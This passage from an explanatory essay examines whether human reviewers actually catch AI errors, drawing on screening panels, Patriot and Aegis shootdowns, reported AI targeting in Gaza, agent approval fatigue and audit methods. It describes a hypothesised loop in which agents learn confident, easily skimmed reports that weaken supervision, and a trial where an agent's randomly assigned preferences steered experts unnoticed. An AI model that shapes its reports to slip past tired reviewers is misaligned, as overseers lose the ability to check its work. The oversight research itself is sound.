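In London, panels did dismiss warnings of cancers that appeared later. The problem there seems to be a lack of grounds for trust more than a lack of trust itself. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should use earlier mammograms, make fewer stray marks, and show the type of abnormality and a confidence level for each mark. They also suggest telling readers how the AI's predictions turned out. Hiding the source of a flag, an idea similar to the separate judgements that Berger and colleagues studied, would be easy to try, but Sossavi's readers dismissed correct findings about as often when they didn't know the source.

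A screening programme could also give its panels more than two options. A pair that can't tell an early warning from a false alarm must now either recall the woman at once or send her home for two or three years. Martiniussen and colleagues think women dismissed at consensus might benefit from personalised follow-up, and Warren and colleagues mention offering some groups an earlier appointment. If the London pairs had overruled the AI but invited those women back after a year, they would have seen about 2,400 women again, roughly 5% of those screened. Of these, 93 had or would develop cancer, about one in 26. That rate is much higher than in ordinary screening, though a repeat mammogram would not catch every cancer, and an interval cancer might appear before the year was up.

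## Working under time pressure, high volume and rank

Breast-screening readers can usually put a difficult case aside and come back to it, but other teams can't, because hundreds more cases are waiting or a missile may be about to hit them. An organisation can then have a qualified person sign at every step of the approval chain and still leave nobody enough time to check what they sign.

### How many cases a team can check

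Suppose the benefits agency's AI produces 60 recommendations an hour, and an official needs 12 minutes to read a file and reach an independent view. Each official can check five claims an hour. If three officials divide the claims between them, they can check 15 of the 60, or 25%. In general, and up to a maximum of 100%,

share checked = (reviewers × 60) / (cases per hour × minutes per check × checkers per case).

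If all three officials have to check every claim, as their three signatures imply, the share falls to 8%.

Suppose the officials divide the claims, check a quarter of them, and approve the rest unread. If they catch 60% of the AI's errors in the claims they check, over-reliance is 85% (1 − 0.25 × 0.6). Even if they caught every error in those claims, it would still be 75%, so better training could achieve little here. To check every claim once, the agency would need 12 officials or an AI that produced only 15 recommendations an hour.

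A short rush does less damage than a persistent overload, because officials can work through the backlog afterwards. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more than they can check, and proposes limiting their load regardless of content.

The formula also assumes that cases can wait to be checked. A team with one case an hour has plenty of capacity according to the formula, but it can't finish a 12-minute check if it has to decide within one minute.

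### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an object on its radar. The crew operated Patriot, a system that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. The radar showed the object as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery, and the object did not answer an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe). The crew fired and hit a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board.

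The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. Some were faults in equipment and software. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for another type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile, based on missile models from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

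The crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had taught them to do. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The British inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement, and that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation also cleared the crew of breaking procedure, but attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry put more weight on how the Army had set up and run the battery.

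On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary did not explain either failure. According to a news report by Thomas Ricks, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, investigators traced the shootdown to operators at both batteries and at a command post. Several people were therefore in a position to question the identification. If both batteries made the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement would have seemed to confirm the identification without adding any evidence for it.

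In another incident, a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three cases and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified some general weaknesses. IFF had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared little information with each other. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

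Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged that eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, its crews would have faced about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

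We can tell little about how well the crews checked from the fact that two aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties. To judge that, we would need to know how many false alarms the crews saw and correctly dismissed. The incidents do show how oversight can fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on ships. Both systems can leave identification to the operators, identify threats automatically and wait for a person to fire, or fire on their own unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services organised their crews.

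Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said operator training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person with full formal control over the decision confirmed the mistaken engagement.

In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be malfunctioning, but it also told them to assume an aircraft was hostile if it did not give the correct IFF response and time was short. Under pressure, the Navy's more sceptical approach could therefore lead to the same mistake as the Army's.

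People can also go wrong by disregarding a system that is right. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two US jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion between the ships and aircraft, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser".

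The cruiser's equipment also failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in its IFF and in the data link that shows where friendly aircraft are. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems. The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, because the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

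| | Equipment and software | Crew | Doctrine and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | Failed IFF, missing codes and communications, broad threat criteria | Fired within the rules | Taught to fire early and trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 (Patriot) | Two batteries misidentified the jet, for reasons the summary does not give | Violated launch procedures | Largely automatic operation |
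| Iranian airliner, 1988 (Aegis) | Identified the aircraft correctly | Reported the opposite of what Aegis showed | Preference for human decisions |
| F/A-18, 2024 (Aegis) | Faulty IFF and data link | Captain misread the situation, and his team did not correct him | Little training with the carrier group |

These cases do not show which service's approach is safer, because the crews faced different threats and the accounts do not include how many aircraft each service identified correctly. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which addresses the failures of 2003 but could slow the response to a heavy missile attack. The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases show that more human control is not enough if the people in control misunderstand what is happening.

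### When the senior person is wrong

Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A military lawyer was the first person in the carrier group to see that something was seriously wrong, after noticing friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

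"Forceful backup" broadly means that subordinates press a correction until the commander responds. The published findings don't establish that rank kept anyone quiet. The sailors may have shared their captain's mistaken view of the situation, and encouraging people to speak up doesn't help if they agree with the person in command.

Airline accidents show the effects of rank more clearly. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes a 1970s simulator study in which captains pretended to pass out as the aircraft came in to land. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control. Fabre expects pilots would do better today because airlines have since changed how crews work.

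A first officer can also speak up without being heard. On First Air flight 6560 in 2011, the first officer noticed the aircraft drifting off course and repeatedly warned the captain. The captain, who had much more experience of Arctic flying, blamed the readings on the nearby magnetic pole. Twelve people died in the crash. On Korean Air cargo flight 8509, by contrast, Fabre says the first officer noticed the captain's fatal error but did nothing, for fear of reprisal. Training first officers to speak up might have helped on the Korean flight, but on the First Air flight the captain needed to listen.

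Abolishing rank would create other dangers. Fabre credits a clear hierarchy with helping the crew that landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, and points out that two first officers were at the controls of Air France Flight 447 when it got into trouble. These are two individual cases, so they can't show how often rank helps or harms.

None of these crews were responding to AI advice, so we can only infer what happens when a senior member endorses an AI's recommendation first. The claims panel's 78% catch rate assumed that three officials each independently catch 40% of errors, can each stop a decision, and speak freely. Suppose instead that the most senior official speaks first and, whenever that official endorses the AI, each junior official voices a doubt only half the time. The panel then stops 62% of errors.

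The senior official's endorsement may also change what the others believe. An AI recommendation to reject the claim and an experienced colleague's agreement seem like two opinions, even if the colleague has read only the AI's summary. Bienefeld and colleagues suggested that people in intensive care find it easier to object when they can point to a machine's data. A junior official who disagrees with both the AI and the senior official has no such support. Recording private votes before the discussion would also help, unless the senior official then ignores them.

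### What is known about reviewing AI-generated targets

In military targeting, the dispute is mainly about volume. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that Israel's army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as potential targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* says the report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. One described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male (quoted in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' account, the list reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, and the sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate.

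If the account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short, because it would pass any male civilian whom Lavender had marked by mistake. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 wrong names. At 20 seconds a name, ten officers working 12-hour days could check the list in under two days. If a proper examination took 30 minutes a name, they would need about five months.

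The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this description in a reply to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm.

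Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the military used such tools in the current war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

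The speed of review remains in dispute. The IDF's description of its rules doesn't refute the allegation that officers spent 20 seconds on each name, because this could happen even under a directive requiring independent examination. One officer's account doesn't show what was typical, either. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", whereas the passage in Longreads attributes it to a single source. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and what they consulted, would help settle the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems.

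Reports from 2026 raise similar concerns about the United States but do not measure how well people review targets. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early US military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced Project Maven, its AI targeting programme, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The rise could have other causes, such as changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that warning from a hearing in Washington. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026) that the strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is his opinion, not an official finding that AI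 chose the target or that reviewers had too little time.

### AI agents that produce more than people can read

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, can create the same problem in an ordinary office. An agent may write code, edit files and call other programs, occasionally stopping to ask permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that its supervisor has to follow a long, fast-moving record of plans, actions and results. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

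Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, because they get less practice at the underlying work and lose track of what the agent is doing. If developers train agents using approvals as a sign of good work, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which might make the agents harder to supervise. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

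The evidence here comes from older research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and early reports from software developers. For example, experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, says that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial tasks. It is therefore unclear how common these habits are or how much damage they do.

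Mitchell and colleagues list remedies but do not test them. Many adapt ideas from other settings, such as having reviewers record their own view first, moving them between tasks, enforcing breaks, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. Two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Even the borrowed ideas may not work as hoped with agents. For example, judging first did not protect the physicians in Schlicker's study from a failing AI. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse for performance reviews.

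Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is still working. The difference is real, but only studies that follow reviewers over months could show whether they adapt.

The remedies also differ in how they affect the share of requests a supervisor can check. Suppose an engineer supervises four agents that each ask for approval 30 times an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. The engineer can check 20 of the 120 requests, or 17%. Requiring a written reason that takes another minute would cut this to 15 requests, or 12.5%. If the company let the agents take routine actions without asking, leaving 30 requests an hour in total, the engineer could check 67% of them, or 50% with the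 written reason.

Measures that make people think harder therefore need to be combined with a cut in the number of requests, or reviewers will have even less time for each one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, including limits on what agents may do without approval and automatic checks of anything that doesn't need human judgement. But in the example, nobody would any longer review the other 90 actions an hour as they happen, so the company would have to be right that they were routine.

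## Testing whether a team's oversight is real

An agency may still not know whether a panel catches the AI's errors, even if it gives its officials enough time, assigns every check and stops senior people from speaking first. Approval and override rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the officials were right.

### Two panels with the same override rate

The claims panel described earlier overrode 15 of 100 recommendations and caught 4 of the AI's 10 errors. Suppose another panel decides the same claims and also overrides 15 recommendations, but catches 9 of the errors.

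| | Original panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 15 | 15 |
| AI errors caught, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Needless overrides, out of 90 | 11 | 6 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 12% | 7% |
| Correct decisions | 83 | 93 |

The two panels override the AI the same number of times, but one makes its decisions worse and the other improves them, so setting a target for overrides wouldn't help. A panel could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random, and nine in ten of the rejected recommendations would have been correct.

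Accuracy does distinguish the panels, but it also depends on the AI. A panel that signed everything without reading it would be right in 90 cases, more than the original panel. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in tests for job candidates who may use an AI. Their "AI floor" is the score someone can get by handing in the AI's own answer, and they recommend measuring it before using a question. An agency can apply the same rule to oversight, and it needs a different test if a panel that approves everything would pass.

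### Measuring discrimination

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well people distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones and how readily they object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong. They can succeed only if they receive the cues in time and are able to notice them.

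Imagine that every recommendation gives an official some degree of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some errors look convincing and some correct recommendations look odd. The official overrides when the doubt passes a certain threshold. Discrimination, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average doubt for wrong and for correct recommendations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition, which assumes two bell curves of equal width and measures the distance in standard deviations. In practice, an agency can calculate it from two rates:

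*d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − *z*(share of correct recommendations overridden)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A panel that overrides at random has a *d′* of 0. The original claims panel has a *d′* of 0.91 (−0.25 + 1.16), and the new panel has a *d′* of 2.78 (1.28 + 1.50).

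An official who becomes more cautious about objecting will override fewer recommendations, both right and wrong, with no change in *d′*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a system's design can shift people's threshold, changing the kinds of errors they make but not their overall performance. Expertise did not prevent this shift.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, where people predicted reoffending individually or in groups. Individuals overrode 47% of the AI's wrong predictions and 37% of its correct ones, a *d′* of about 0.26. Groups overrode 32% and 24%, a *d′* of about 0.24. This suggests that groups overrode the AI less often but were no better at telling its wrong predictions from its correct ones.

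This calculation is rough because it uses averages across people who each judged only six cases, and the *d′* of an average is not the average of everyone's *d′*. The published spreads suggest that the true gap between groups and individuals could be as large as about 0.4 in either direction, which is larger than either score. The experiment therefore gives no sign that discussion improved discrimination, but it can't rule out an improvement.

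### More information, more agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people spot more errors when they can see how an AI reached its advice. Working alone, 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, using photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The *d′* values below come from applying the formula to the published rates.

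| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | *d′* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

Participants who saw a richer display followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Chance could easily explain the differences in *d′*. Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, so a company that tested the richer display by accuracy alone would conclude that its oversight had improved. Even the most accurate group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

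The separate verdicts persuaded people mainly when they agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, which was a fair way to isolate the effect of visible agreement. In a real system, though, agreement may well be a sign that the advice is correct, and being persuaded by it would then be more sensible. The participants were also ordinary car buyers, not professional dealers, whom the researchers excluded.

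### Experts who followed a coin flip

An agency can calculate *d′* only when it knows which recommendations were wrong, but many expert decisions have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions themselves when they hand work to an AI agent.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals trained to estimate cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

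The analysis involved four choices, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

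Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Assuming that nobody deliberately went against the agent, this means the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. The agent also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

A separate coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a supervisor who reviews only the final recommendation will miss most of the agent's influence.

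Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

These figures are weaker evidence of poor oversight than they first appear. None of the options was wrong, so the trial measured deference rather than failure to catch errors. People persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it, and people explaining a choice of method usually give reasons without naming who suggested it. The choices about the farms had no real consequences. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

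The participants worked alone, but the result is worrying for teams. Suppose three analysts use agents that all lean the same way, and each follows the agent 86% of the time. If their choices are otherwise independent, all three will agree about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each chose at random. Their manager could easily mistake this agreement for three independent judgments.

### Why time and explanations mislead

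Nobody could have detected this deference by timing or interviewing the participants, who spent an hour on the analysis, remembered most of their decisions accurately and gave sensible reasons. The students who checked circuit boards after a robot also searched for about as long as those working alone, but missed more defects.

Neither long reviews nor a large amount of finished work proves that people are checking, although very short reviews can rule it out. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result. They may be a partial exception to the deference seen in the randomised trial,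 though 20 people are too few to show how common this is.

An agency could test for deference by randomly varying the AI's recommendation and measuring how closely the panel's decisions follow it, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did. It should use closed claims so that the random recommendations don't affect anyone's benefits.

### Reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

People who check an AI can succeed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds. The court can then rule for the company without a trial, but court staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. For example, the debt must not be too old.

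The researchers built an AI that judges whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the passages it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the AI and some without. Average accuracy across the requirements was about 88% for students without the AI, 93% for the AI alone, and 94% for students with the AI. In relative terms, students with the AI were 6.0% more accurate than those without it, and they were 25.9% faster. Their one-point lead over the AI alone could be due to chance.

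The students caught most of the AI's mistakes. The paper doesn't give an overall rate, but its accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 decisions and the students working with it made about 90. If they caught just over half of the AI's mistakes, they must also have overruled about 38, or 3%, of its correct recommendations. That gives a *d′* of about 1.9, and it would be higher if they caught more. This is another rough calculation, but the result is far above the 0.2 to 0.4 for used cars and reoffending.

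The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A student can check a quoted payment date against the court file in seconds, but no one can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The quotations may also have helped, but every group that used the AI had them, so the experiment can't show how much. Some over-reliance remained. For example, students with the AI spotted 12 of 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, compared with 13 for students without it.

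When the researchers checked a random sample of the real court's decisions against the files, they found that it had granted all 92 default judgments, including six with defects that should have prevented them. In the experiment, students without the AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. This suggests that the court's review had become largely nominal. It doesn't show that the students were better lawyers, because they had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys have about four. The paper calls a student with the AI a "team", but the students did not work with each other, so a panel might do better or worse.

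### How to run an audit

In an audit of a claims panel, each official should privately record "approve", "refuse" or "undecided" for a random sample of claims before seeing the AI's recommendation. Even if this doesn't improve the decisions, the records show which mistakes the officials would have made anyway and which they made after seeing the AI's answer or hearing their colleagues.

The agency then inserts test claims with known errors. It could make these by attaching wrong recommendations to closed claims whose correct outcomes independent experts have confirmed. Some should instead lack a needed warning, to test for omission errors. The agency also needs to insert claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise a panel that rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Someone outside the panel has to remove all the test claims before the agency issues any letters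 or payments.

Inserted errors should be rare, because people search differently when they expect to find something. If the panel decides 100 claims a week and the AI gets 10 wrong, two inserted errors would raise its apparent error rate only from 10% to about 12%. The inserted errors should also stay secret because, as Peh and colleagues note about test questions in general, an item that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did.

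Even so, the results will probably overstate how well the panel catches the AI's errors. The AI's real errors tend to fall on claims that are also hard for people, while an invented error may be easier to spot. Modelling the inserted errors on the AI's past mistakes would reduce this problem, but the agency can only use the mistakes it has already found.

The agency should record how many errors each official catches and how many the panel catches. Suppose it inserts 20 errors, at least one official privately rejects the recommendation in 15 of them, and the panel overrides 12. No official caught the first five errors, and the panel accepted another three even though at least one official had privately rejected them. Better information or training might help officials catch the five, but the agency should address the three by changing how the panel deliberates. Recording individual results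 also lets the agency give officials the kind of feedback that kept paired checkers working hard in Berlin.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the panel caught 12 of them (60%), the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from roughly 39% to 78%. Even if it caught all 20, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 84%. If it caught 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%, but at two errors a week this would take nearly a year. An agency with ten panels could estimate its overall catch rate in five weeks, but it couldn't reliably rank the panels.

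The errors also need to vary. Peh and colleagues point out that how well someone does on performance tests consistently depends heavily on which tasks they get. A panel that catches every wrong date may still miss a specialist's letter that contradicts the AI.

The audit also has to check whether the officials have the time and authority to act on what they find. Suppose a manager restores the AI's answer in 5 of the 12 cases that the panel overrode. Only 7 of the 20 errors are then corrected, so the agency's effective catch rate is 35%, however alert the officials are. The audit should also check the panel members' expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts from people trained to detect AI failures, and an official who knows disability law may know little about how such systems fail.

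Real outcomes can reveal errors that nobody thought to insert. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but they miss wrongful payments, because the people who receive those don't appeal. Many people with valid claims also never appeal when they are refused. The agency therefore needs officials who were not involved in the original decisions to review a random sample of approvals and unchallenged refusals, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the panel's decision.

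Finally, the agency should repeat the audit whenever the AI changes, because a new version may make different mistakes and people may check it differently. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them a better or worse AI to help. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. But the cause is uncertain because, as Collins points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The stated accuracy also differed.

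An update to the AI can make a useful panel harmful even if the panel's members behave exactly as before. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the new panel in the table still catches 90% of errors and needlessly overrides 7% of correct recommendations. In 100 cases, it would correct about two wrong recommendations and override between six and seven correct ones. The panel would still be right 93% of the time, but the AI alone would be right 98% of the time. The panel would distinguish correct from incorrect recommendations as well as before, but it would need stronger evidence before objecting, unless wrongful refusals matter far more than undue payments.

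### What courts and regulators have accepted

Legal tests of human involvement have mostly covered powers and procedures, not whether people catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Those that called for "meaningful" oversight generally described it as oversight by people who could override the algorithm, understood how it worked and considered all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. They ruled out rubber-stamping, but none defined what would be enough.

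Green cites guidance from a group of EU data protection authorities in 2018 and the UK's data protection regulator in 2020, both of which warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. The two claims panels would get the same result on such a test, since both override 15% of recommendations. A panel that rightly accepted almost all of a very accurate AI's recommendations could also fail it.

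In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, and that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The deference trial adds a practical problem, because people can sincerely regard a decision as their own when a coin flip largely determined it. A judge's private view, recorded before seeing the score, would be better evidence of what the judge would have decided without it.

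Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is harder still. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which might count as unfair by the system provider's benchmark. But the gap is a single person, and it is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept that benchmark. If people can reasonably disagree about whether the shortlist was unfair, it is difficult to show that automation bias led the overseer to approve it. Inserted errors avoid this problem because experts agree on the answers beforehand. But even if an audit finds that a panel misses 60% of inserted errors, that doesn't prove the panel missed an error in a particular claimant's case.

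### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green mainly argues that oversight rules can do harm. Most of the evidence in his review suggests that people can't reliably do what the rules require. They follow wrong advice, and their overrides are often wrong. An agency can nevertheless point to its human reviewers as proof that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewers, who had no say in choosing the system.

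In an example Green gives, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose reviewers had caught 90% of its false matches and kept every true one. Out of 100 matches, about 10 false and 4 true ones would have remained, so about 70% of the people the reviewers confirmed would have been the wrong people. Even excellent reviewers would not justify continuing to use a system with that error rate.

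Sterz and colleagues answer that the research is mixed. In some tasks, for instance, people are more accurate when the system narrows their options to a short list. Sterz and colleagues add that because laws require effective oversight, someone has to work out what makes it effective. Banks accepts that oversight is unreliable but argues that researchers have focused too much on one person and one machine. She thinks oversight also depends on how well the people who use a system work with each other, with its developers and with the people it affects. Her theory is plausible, but it needs evidence that better relationships lead people to catch more errors.

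Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he considers it an open question how much oversight can improve. The default-judgment study supports the view that people can check an AI well when the questions are factual and the evidence is at hand. It doesn't address Green's point about legitimacy, because people can be good at catching errors in a system that nobody should be using.

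Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works, then publish the evidence for public review and approval. This could delay useful tools, which would harm the people whose cases are waiting. In Los Angeles, the existing review was letting defective claims through without any AI. But the trial with law students shows that researchers can gather some of the evidence Green asks for before a court relies on a system. The next test would involve the court's own staff and allow them four minutes per case.
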